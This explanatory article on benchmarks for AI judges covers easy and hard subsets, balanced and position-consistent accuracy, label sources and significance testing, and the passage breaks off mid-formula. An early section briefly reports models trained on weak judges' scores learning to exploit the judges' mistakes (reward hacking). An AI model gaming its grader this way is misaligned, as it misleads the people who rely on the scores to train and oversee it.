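# Easy and hard subsets in benchmarks for AI judges

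## What a judge benchmark measures

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the answers of other AI models. Some judges are language models prompted to read one answer, or two side by side, and give a verdict. Others are reward models, which are trained to score an answer numerically, with higher scores for better answers. A judge benchmark is a set of judging tasks with known correct verdicts. Researchers run a judge on every task and count how often it gives the correct verdict. Many benchmark builders also divide the tasks into easy and hard subsets, because two judges with nearly the same overall score can differ widely on the hard tasks.

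### Why judges need testing

Models produce a lot of output, and having people read it is slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists three jobs that AI judges now do instead: scoring and ranking models, supplying the rewards used to train them, and picking the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use. An unreliable judge can undermine any of these.

The ranking of AI systems can change with the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models from three companies judge the same 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sees responses from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. They compared each judge's ranking of the nine systems with the ranking from the human votes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and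 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two judges closest to the human ranking each reversed two, and the furthest reversed fifteen. All three were low-cost models, so size did not predict agreement. Han and Kim add that agreeing with the voters does not prove a judge correct.

When a judge's scores are used to train a model, the judge's mistakes can become more common, because training pushes the model towards whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy graders, reports a case in which a weak judge credited answers for meeting medical criteria. Among the criteria newly credited as training went on, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based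 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges made exploitation of the judge's mistakes much rarer but did not eliminate it.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well a judge's scores identify the best answer. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a figure that many teams would accept. Yet choosing the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would achieve. Much of the correlation arose because both sets of scores were low for all the answers to some prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt.

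### Two kinds of item

An item is one judging task. In the most common format, it is a question with two answers, and the judge has to say which is better. JudgeBench consists of such pairs on difficult subjects, as does much of RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models. Tan and colleagues show an item that asks for the capacity, in bits, of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The correct answer gives 0.5 bits. The other gives 0.7925 because it uses the total output power in the formula where only the signal's share belongs. Both look like competent short derivations. A prompted judge reads the two answers together, while a reward model scores each separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as its choice.

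In the other main format, the judge is given one answer and one criterion from a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 such items. One criterion asks whether a list is ordered by publishing date from oldest to newest. Another asks whether a response fits the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, which requires much more interpretation.

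Judges also give ratings, say from 1 to 5, but *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs as the dominant format. Landesberg tested the same GPT-5 model on 7,000 pairs in two formats. When it scored each answer separately, it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs and captured 21.1% of the possible gain from choosing well. When it compared the two answers directly, ties fell to 3.9% and the captured gain rose to 61.2%. The pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes both figures look better. A benchmark score therefore describes a judge in a particular format and may not carry over to another.

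### Where the right verdicts come from

An item's reference label is the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct. Benchmark builders get these labels in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

The obvious way to label a comparison is to ask people which answer they prefer. This suits matters of taste and tone, but a single vote is noisy. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 comparisons in which three AI judges from different companies had each chosen one answer. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an odd choice, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. Tan and colleagues distrust crowdsourced preference altogether on hard technical questions, because people short of time may favour the longer or more plausible answer over the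 correct one.

Tan and colleagues instead started from questions with checkable answers, such as exam questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. They sampled several responses to each question, graded them automatically, and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The automatic grader rejected some correct responses over trivial formatting, so they had a second model check the solutions and dropped every response on which the two checks disagreed. Because the labels rest mainly on the final result, a response that reaches the right result by bad reasoning can still be labeled the better one.

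A builder can instead introduce the error deliberately. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to expand a known correct answer into a short explanation and then write a flawed counterpart. Each flawed version contains one of four faults: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overextended claim, or a missing qualification. The builder knows which answer has the fault, so the pair needs no separate labelling. But the items reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them. When a Claude model wrote the flawed answers, judges scored up to 40 points lower, although their order stayed much the same on most of the measures.

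The last source of labels is agreement among models. Pan and colleagues accept a label when strong models agree on it and discard the other items. This method is practical for thousands of items. When two people checked a sample of 160, their verdicts matched the labels 85% of the time, so a judge marked wrong on one of these items may occasionally be right.

### Three measures of accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. On pairs, a judge that flips a coin scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first answer, if the benchmark's builders have put the better answer first in exactly half the pairs. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an evaluation of several judges on public benchmarks, one judge scored 58.1% on a set where always answering "first" also scores 58.1%, and inspection of its verdicts showed that it had given the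 same answer every time. *JudgeSense* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the same position scores exactly 50%.

Yes-or-no items pose a different problem, because one answer is often much more common than the other. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 items, 83 of which violate a rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless items. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, about 90% to Judge A's 85%, but a judge that never flags anything would score higher still, at 91.7%.

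Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by taking the two groups separately:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on "yes" items + accuracy on "no" items) / 2

Judge A now leads 81% to 75%, and the judge that never flags anything drops to 50%. Any judge whose answers don't depend on the content scores 50% on average. If it answers "yes" with probability p, it gets a share p of the "yes" items and a share 1 − p of the "no" items right, and the mean of these is one half for any p.

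Collot and colleagues also prefer balanced accuracy because it determines how much of a real difference between two models appears in a judge's results. Suppose a judge flags a share t of real violations and a share u of harmless answers. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report a rate of tx + u(1 − x). The difference between two models' reported rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by t − u. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Judge A has a J of 0.61, so a real difference of ten points between two models would appear as 6.1 points; with Judge B it would appear as 4.9. Balanced accuracy is somewhat unstable when one group is small. In the example, half the score depends on 83 items, and changing a single verdict among them moves balanced accuracy by 0.6 points.

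Position-consistent accuracy measures how well a judge compares pairs of answers. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and earns credit only if it picks the better answer both times. Li and colleagues require correctness as well as consistency because, they argue, a judge that is consistently wrong is no more useful than an erratic one. A judge that guesses at random has a ½ × ½ chance of being right both times, so its expected score is 25%.

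The measure has a simple relation to plain accuracy. When a judge changes its choice after the swap, it has been right once and wrong once. If there are no ties, then:

position-consistent accuracy = average accuracy over both orders − half the share of pairs on which the choice changes

The penalty is much larger for prompted judges than for reward models. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a prompted judge changed its choice on 21.9% of pairs, which would lower its score by about 11 points. A reward model, which receives one answer at a time, changed its choice on 0.2%.

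The guessing baseline is 25% only for a judge that guesses afresh each time. A judge that always picks the first answer switches its choice when the order is swapped, so it scores zero. A reward model that gave each answer a fixed but meaningless number would pick the same answer in both orders and score 50%. Published comparisons do not always allow for these differences. Tan and colleagues score both orders but use 50% as the baseline for random guessing, and they describe GPT-4o with a plain prompt, at 50.9%, as no better than guessing. The baseline for a prompted judge that flips a coin should be 25%, or a third if it also declares ties at random, since their rule accepts one right verdict and a tie. GPT-4o scored well above both. For the reward models in the same study, 50% is the right baseline.

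### What an easy/hard split is

An easy/hard split divides a benchmark's items by how likely judges are to get them wrong, and each judge gets a separate score on each part. Difficulty depends on the group of judges. An item that small models often get wrong may be easy for large ones, and a subset that was hard when it was built may not be hard for newer judges.

Dividing a benchmark by subject shows where a judge is strong but does not rank the items by difficulty. JudgeBench has sections for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Coding was the best section for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, with 100%, and the worst for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 26%, so no single order of the subjects from easy to hard would fit both judges. Hard items can also be spread fairly evenly across categories. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which is divided by both difficulty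 and type of instruction, they make up 39% to 46% of each type.

Benchmark builders have four main ways to decide which items are hard. They can run several judges and treat the items on which the judges disagree as hard, as Pan and colleagues do. They can also look for pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality, which are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a poor one. Some builders make items hard on purpose by planting subtle errors or giving the worse answer an attractive, polished style. Finally, they can fit a statistical model to many judges' right and wrong verdicts to estimate the difficulty of each item together with the ability of each judge. This approach is called item response theory and comes from educational testing.

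A builder needs judges' verdicts to split a benchmark by disagreement or fitted difficulty, but can pair close answers or plant errors without running the judges under test. Li and colleagues used both approaches to make two hard subsets from the same material. The first has 245 items on which at least one of their seven judges had erred, and the second has 139 items that another model made harder without reference to those errors.

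## What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. Judge A gets 98% of the easy items right and 75% of the hard ones. Judge B gets 97% and 60%. Over all 1,000 items, their accuracies are 93.4% and 89.6%. A leads by only 3.8 points overall, but by 15 points on the hard items.

The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the two parts:

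overall gap = (easy share × easy gap) + (hard share × hard gap) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 points

Two judges can differ a lot on hard items but only a little in overall accuracy, for three reasons. Both may score so close to 100% on the easy items that they can barely differ there (a ceiling effect). The hard items may make up a small share of the benchmark (dilution). Or one judge may do better on the easy items and the other on the hard ones (cancellation).

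### The ceiling effect

On the 800 easy items, A makes 16 errors and B makes 24. B makes 50% more errors, but its accuracy is only one point lower (97% versus 98%) because both are close to 100%.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents human preference data and reward models trained on it, describes RewardBench as no longer relevant for comparing the best reward models, partly because top scores had passed 95%. Among the prompted judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 90.9% on 1,500 RewardBench items and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 92.5%. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 scored 71.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%.

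A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a figure, and researchers usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. The RewardBench gap is about 1.6 standard errors, while the JudgeBench gap is about 6.7, even though it comes from fewer than a quarter as many items. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference.

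*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws its standard and hard sets from the same pool of questions. The judge sees an answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the first is correct. On the 2,000 standard items, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B differed by one item, scoring 95.85% and 95.80%. On the 1,000 hard items, they scored 87.9% and 71.8%. This comparison is unfair to Qwen3-32B, because it was one of the five models whose disagreements determined which items counted as hard. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b, which were not used in the selection, also differed by one item on the standard set, and scored 79.7% and 84.3% on the hard set. Scores near the ceiling on the standard set therefore hid a difference within both pairs, but a much smaller one in the second.

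The hard set also has a different mix of labels. Half the answers in the standard set are wrong, but 709 of the 1,000 in the hard set are, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50% on the standard set and 70.9% on the hard one. A rule-based checker called math-verify also scored higher on the hard set (76.0%) than on the standard one (67.0%), which would be expected of a checker that rejects too many answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, would remove this advantage.

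*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, divided by the standard error of that gap. It calls a benchmark saturated if this ratio is small and the scores are near the highest level observed. By this definition, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the top models' scores are close together but not near a ceiling. A hard subset can also stagnate if its pairs are so hard that every judge is guessing and scores around 50%.

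### Dilution

Hard items make up 20% of the example benchmark. If they made up 3%, the two judges would be only 1.4 points apart overall, although A would still lead by 15 points on the hard items.

The share of contested items varies widely between real benchmarks. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three benchmarks for judges of software work and sorted the items by how much the human raters agreed. The most contested group made up 3–12% of the code summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language, and 45–50% of the commit messages, which are the notes programmers attach to their changes.

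He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For ratings of how adequately a summary covers the code, alpha was 0.75 over all items and 0.01 in the contested group. Items that divide human raters are not always the ones that AI judges get wrong, but a judge's overall accuracy likewise depends very little on its results in a group that makes up a few percent of the items.

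### Testing the gap

Dropping the easy items from the example widens the gap from 3.8 points to 15. Whether the wider gap is stronger evidence that A is the better judge depends on its standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the gap between two independent scores, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

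| Items | Judge A | Judge B | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 (800 easy, 200 hard) | 93.4% | 89.6% | 3.8 | 1.24 | 3.1 |
| Only the 200 hard items | 75% | 60% | 15 | 4.62 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 items, all hard | 75% | 60% | 15 | 2.07 | 7.3 |

Scoring the judges on only the 200 hard items makes the gap between them about 3.9 times as large and its standard error about 3.7 times as large, so confidence in the gap hardly changes. Isolating these items adds no data, since they were already in the benchmark. The subset is still useful because it shows where the judges differ and by how much.

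Confidence in A's lead does rise if the builder uses only hard items. With 1,000 of them, the same 15-point gap is 7.3 standard errors, and about 177 would establish the lead as firmly as the 1,000 mixed items. But if one candidate in five is hard, the builder has to screen about 5,000 candidates to find 1,000 hard items. This screening is done only once, and every later comparison of judges benefits from it.

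A very small sample is not enough, even when the items are hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, grants that a single success can be convincing when it is very unlikely to be luck, as when a model solves an important open problem. A single correct judgment is much less convincing, because guesses are often right.

### Why only disagreements count

The table treats the two scores as if A and B had judged different items. In practice they judge the same ones, which allows a sharper test. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. The overall gap is then (b − c)/n. If the judges were equally good, each item on which they differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference b − c would then have a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the test is:

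z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The formula for z no longer includes the total number of items. Items that both judges get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to b or c. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data, uses the square of z as its statistic. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative version, which subtracts 1 from the absolute value of b − c before squaring.

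The accuracies of A and B don't determine b and c, so suppose that A alone is right on 50 hard items and 18 easy ones, and B alone on 20 hard items and 10 easy ones. These counts fit the accuracies in the example. The judges differ on 98 items, and the other 902 have no effect on the test. Over the whole benchmark, z is 38/√98, or 3.8. On the hard subset, it is 30/√70, or 3.6. Dropping the easy items slightly weakens the evidence because the judges differ on 28 of them. Adding 10,000 items that both judges get right would leave z at 3.8 but shrink the overall gap to about a third of a percentage point.

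How much pairing helps depends on whether the judges tend to get the same items wrong. Miller shows that the variance of the gap falls as the two sets of scores become more correlated. Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. That is roughly 30% smaller than the unpaired standard error.

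Some disagreements are only noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice as a judge on the same 500 prompts, with the same answers and instructions. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. In a paired test, random changes like these increase b + c but don't, on average, increase the gap between b and c, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

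Averaging several verdicts on each item reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest gap that can be detected between two typical models is, according to Wang, about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, about 8 with a paired one, and 2 to 4 with a paired one that also uses averaging.

### Cancellation

Judge A leads on both the easy and hard items in the example, so the overall score still ranks the judges correctly. But when each judge is better on one subset, their leads can cancel out. With 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, a judge that leads by one percentage point on the easy items ties overall with a judge that leads by four points on the hard ones.

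*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. Each judge then saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified solution, and decided whether the answer was correct.

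Vaugrante and Hagendorff then divided the items by how many of the 60 designs agreed. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 items, and at least 90%, but not all, agreed on another 124. Agreement was below 90% on the remaining 47, which they called ambiguous and labelled by hand. For all other items, they used the majority verdict as the reference label.

At default reasoning effort, GLM-5.3 scored 96.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.5%. On the ambiguous items they scored 60.3% and 70.2%. Each model judged every item three times, once with each prompt, and the error counts show how the totals came out nearly level:

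| Items | Verdicts per model | GLM-5.3 errors | Claude Haiku 4.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement (429) | 1,287 | 0 | 0 |
| Near agreement (124) | 372 | 3 | 21 |
| Ambiguous (47) | 141 | 56 | 42 |
| All (600) | 1,800 | 59 | 63 |

Haiku made 18 more errors than GLM on the near-agreement items and 14 fewer on the ambiguous ones, so their error totals differ by four in 1,800 verdicts.

The ten-point gap on the ambiguous items is weak evidence that Haiku is the better judge of hard cases. The three verdicts on each item are not independent, and if the sample size is taken as 47 items, the gap is about one standard error. Even with all 141 verdicts treated as independent, it is only 1.8. At low reasoning effort the lead disappears, with GLM scoring 64.5% and Haiku 63.8%. GLM's advantage on the near-agreement items is somewhat firmer, at 2.2 standard errors when each item counts once.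 But the labels there are the judges' own majority verdicts, so a judge that was right when most were wrong would be marked wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that labels derived from the judges weaken their findings on accuracy.

A larger difference in the same data is much harder to attribute to chance. At default effort, gpt-oss 120b scored 98.0% overall and Gemini 3.7 Flash 93.9%. On the ambiguous items they scored 83.0% and 34.0%, a gap of more than five standard errors even with a sample size of 47. Gemini made 73 more errors than gpt-oss, 69 of them on those 47 items, which make up less than 8% of the benchmark. The overall scores dilute this gap but don't hide a reversal, since gpt-oss was also ahead on the near-agreement items. Nearly all of Gemini's errors on the ambiguous items came from accepting wrong answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers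 from a model made by the same company.

Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they make each kind of error. Over all 600 items, GLM accepted a wrong answer 51 times and rejected a correct one 8 times. For Haiku, the counts were 34 and 29. That difference matters to someone using a judge to keep wrong answers out of a training set.

A score on a hard subset is also an average, and it can hide similar differences. On the 139-item hard subset from Li and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.1% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 68.3%. On the 30 of those items where the worse answer left out a necessary qualification, Haiku scored 33.3% and Llama 56.7%. Thirty items are too few to measure that gap precisely, but across all seven judges in the study, those with higher overall scores did not tend to score better on omissions.

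## Splitting by disagreement among judges

The easiest way to find hard items is to give each one to several judges and keep those on which they disagree. If the verdict is yes or no, at least one judge must be wrong on every disputed item. Pan and colleagues used this method to build both subsets of RubricEval, their benchmark of yes-or-no criteria.

### From 20,685 criteria to two subsets

Pan and colleagues took 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria from existing benchmarks. People had written or checked every criterion. For each instruction, a model drawn at random from a pool of nine open models wrote an answer, so the failures in the answers are mistakes that models really make. The sorting then has three stages:

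1. Four base judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) read an answer together with its whole list of criteria and give all their verdicts at once. Pan and colleagues discard every criterion on which the four agree.
2. The same judges then check each disputed criterion separately and explain their verdicts. The criteria on which they now agree form the Easy subset, with 2,034 items.
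3. Two stronger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, act as arbiters. They read the base judges' explanations for each criterion still in dispute and give their own verdicts. If the arbiters agree, the item enters the Hard subset, which has 1,452 items. Otherwise Pan and colleagues drop it.

An Easy item is therefore one that four capable judges disagreed about at first and then settled. The benchmark leaves out criteria that all four judged alike at the first attempt, and keeps only 17% of the original criteria. A judge's score on Easy probably understates its accuracy on an ordinary list of criteria, and no weighted average of its scores on the two subsets will give that accuracy.

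The first two stages differ only in format, and that alone makes many items easier. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the sorting, in both formats on a sample of the items. Its balanced accuracy on Easy items rose from 77.2% when it judged whole lists to 88.0% when it judged one criterion at a time. On Hard items it rose about half as much, from 57.6% to 62.8%. GPT-4.1 gained more on Easy items (79.8% to 95.7%), but it was a base judge, so its verdicts on single criteria had matched the label on every Easy item when the subset was built.

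The effect of long lists of criteria varies with the material. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with several criteria per call. On long transcripts of coding agents, every judge lost accuracy, often more than ten points, once a call held four or five criteria. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. RubricEval has about five criteria per instruction, so some of its Easy items may be hard only when judged as part of a list.

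### How accurate the labels are

To choose a labelling method, Pan and colleagues built a reference set of 506 cases with human labels. They started with 253 cases on which four AI judges had disagreed, and two people labelled each one. GPT-4.1 then made a small edit to each answer to reverse the correct verdict, and people checked that the edit had worked. Adding the edited cases doubled the set and gave it equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels.

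| Labelling method | Cases | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of all four base judges | Undisputed | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Majority vote of the base judges | Disputed | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| Best single judge (o3) | Disputed | 79.9% | 0.60 |
| Arbitration | Disputed | 85.4% | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

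A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when two sets of verdicts match no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always match. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, chance agreement is about 50%, so a majority vote that is right 69.5% of the time scores only 0.39. Majority voting would have given the Hard subset very poor labels.

Arbitration does better than o3 alone, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The pipeline keeps a label only when both arbiters agree. If the 85.4% covers only those cases, part of the gain comes from leaving out the cases where they disagreed, while o3 alone labeled every case.

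Agreement in the human check of 160 finished items was 85.0% (kappa 0.70), which is lower than expected from the reference set. If unanimous labels were 96.6% accurate and arbitrated ones 85.4%, the benchmark's overall accuracy should be about 92%, and the observed agreement is more than two standard errors below that. The gap may exist because half the reference cases were edited to satisfy or break the criterion, which may make them clearer than natural answers. Some of the mismatches may also be human errors.

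### Scores on the two subsets

On both subsets, Pan and colleagues tested four judges that were neither base judges nor arbiters. This matters because, as He and colleagues explain for human raters, selecting items by raters' disagreement automatically lowers those raters' measured agreement.

| Judge | Easy (balanced accuracy) | Hard (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
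| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

The scores span 5.5 points on Easy and 19.9 on Hard. Qwen3-235B leads gpt-oss-120b by 0.3 points on Easy but trails it by 12 points on Hard.

The judges' scores are further apart on Hard than on Easy, even relative to sampling error. Treating the scores as plain accuracies gives a rough standard error for each gap. The gap between the best and worst judge is then about 5 standard errors on Easy and about 12 on Hard, although Hard has fewer items. The gap between Qwen and gpt-oss is 0.3 standard errors on Easy and 7 on Hard. The true standard errors are larger, because balanced accuracy depends heavily on whichever label is rarer, but the extra error is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

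The change in the judges' order is less certain than the gap between their scores. Pan and colleagues average the scores for four types of instruction with equal weight, so the 110 Hard items with compositional instructions, which contain conditions or chained steps, count for as much as the 595 based on system prompts. Weighting each type by its number of items puts gpt-oss 1.6 points ahead of Qwen on Easy, so the order no longer changes between Easy and Hard. It also widens the range of scores on Hard to 26 points.

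On the Hard system-prompt items, the published scores for Qwen3-235B and o3-mini are identical to two decimal places on both of the study's measures, which may be a copying error. Without those items, gpt-oss still leads Qwen by 10.4 points on Hard.

GPT-4o scored 48.5% and 49.5% on two of the four types of Hard item, which is no better than guessing, so those items could not distinguish it from a weaker judge. They are not impossible, though, since Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in building the benchmark, scored 83.0% on Hard.

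Results are more mixed on another benchmark with a disputed subset. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had six judges check 624 citations in a long report. They decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions. The judges disagreed on 378 of these. A person settled all 378, so the subset keeps cases that two arbiters might have failed to resolve.

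Leung and colleagues then scored eight judges using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a judge's "pass" verdicts that are right with the share of real passes it finds. On relevance, the gap between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 0.21 on the full set to 0.41 on the disputed cases. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780 and overtook Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 0.750 to 0.672. Opus was one of the six judges whose disagreements defined the subset, so the selection may have lowered its score. GPT-5.4-mini's rise does not show that the disputed cases were easier for it, because F1 tends to be higher when passes are more common, and only 18% of citations in the full set passed on factual support.

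### Difficulty, vagueness and quirks

Items that judges disagree on tend to be hard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using 1,000 items from a language-understanding test. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' majority verdict was correct on 90.9% of the 319 items on which all nine agreed, and on 63.1% of the other 681.

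But judges can also disagree because the criterion is vague. Leung and colleagues' relevance prompt includes the question of whether the source provides supporting information for the claim, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support. When a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, some judges passed it and others did not. This was the most common cause of disagreement about relevance.

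*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar split over Thai bar-exam essays. All the graders saw the same omission in a candidate's answer, but one human examiner took the strict view in all three contested cases, two took a generous view, and three AI judges gave marks in between. The regulations did not settle which was right. If a hard subset includes items like these, its scores partly measure whether a judge shares the labeler's interpretation.

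Judges disagree less on criteria about plainly observable features. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed relatively well on whether a model had refused a violent request, but less well on criteria that require more interpretation.

One way to tell whether an item is hard or vague is to check whether people also disagree about it. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two native speakers and two AI judges mark 4,018 answers to riddles from many cultures. When the AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the AI judges agreed. Disagreement among AI judges is therefore a useful warning that people may find an answer hard to mark. But the two people agreed in the other 73% of these cases, which suggests that most of these answers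 had a clear verdict that one of the AI judges missed. Kohli likewise found only a modest correlation (0.30) between how much the nine models disagreed on an item and how much the hundred people did.

A dispute can also come from a single judge's quirk. Of the 378 disputed decisions in the study by Leung and colleagues, 44% had only one dissenter and 12% were evenly split. RubricEval treats three-to-one and two-to-two splits the same way, although a three-to-one split may be due more to the dissenter than to the item.

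A judge's quirks can make even clear criteria hard for it. Whether a list is in the right order is a matter of fact, and gpt-oss-120b matched RubricEval's labels on 94.7% of the criteria about ordering. GPT-4o matched them on only 61.3%, compared with 72.0% on criteria about keeping to a persona.

Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three leading judges on 2,458 criterion checks that people had labelled. On average, the judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the judge than on the criterion, but this may be slightly too strong. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% and 7% if their errors were independent, so some criteria were evidently harder for all three.

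Some disagreement is chance variation in a judge's verdicts. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common choice for that pair. The study used only 29 pairs, chosen because the answers were close in quality. Verdicts can be much steadier when a judge checks a single criterion. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

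When most criteria are clear, even rare random errors can send many of them to the second stage. Suppose chance splits the four base judges on 5% of 20,000 clear criteria, which sends 1,000 to the second stage. If the errors there are independent of the earlier ones, the judges would split again on only about 50, and most of the 1,000 would end up in Easy. RubricEval's second stage therefore filters out random errors well, but not consistent ones. If one base judge habitually misreads a certain type of criterion, it will dissent both times, and the criterion will go to arbitration even if the other three judges find it trivial.

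### When every judge makes the same mistake

Searching for disagreement misses any yes-or-no item that all the judges get wrong, because they all give the same verdict. In RubricEval, a shared mistake at the first stage removes the item from the benchmark. A shared mistake at the second stage puts the item in the Easy subset with the wrong label, so a better judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

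Judges err on the same items much more often than they would if their errors were independent. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong answer, so a filter that selects items by disagreement would have missed them. But 22 of the 51 are not clear failures, because fewer than half the people had chosen the answer that Kohli counted as correct.

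Using a judge with a different design may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Most of the criteria in the study used graded scales, and the judges tended to be stricter than the human raters, so some of the shared errors may come from unwritten conventions that the raters followed.

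The two judges in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shared about two-thirds of their errors. They were especially lenient towards strong models, and both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had marked as not fully correct. A hard subset based on these judges' disagreements would leave out those answers, although a good judge should catch such convincing mistakes.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

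effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

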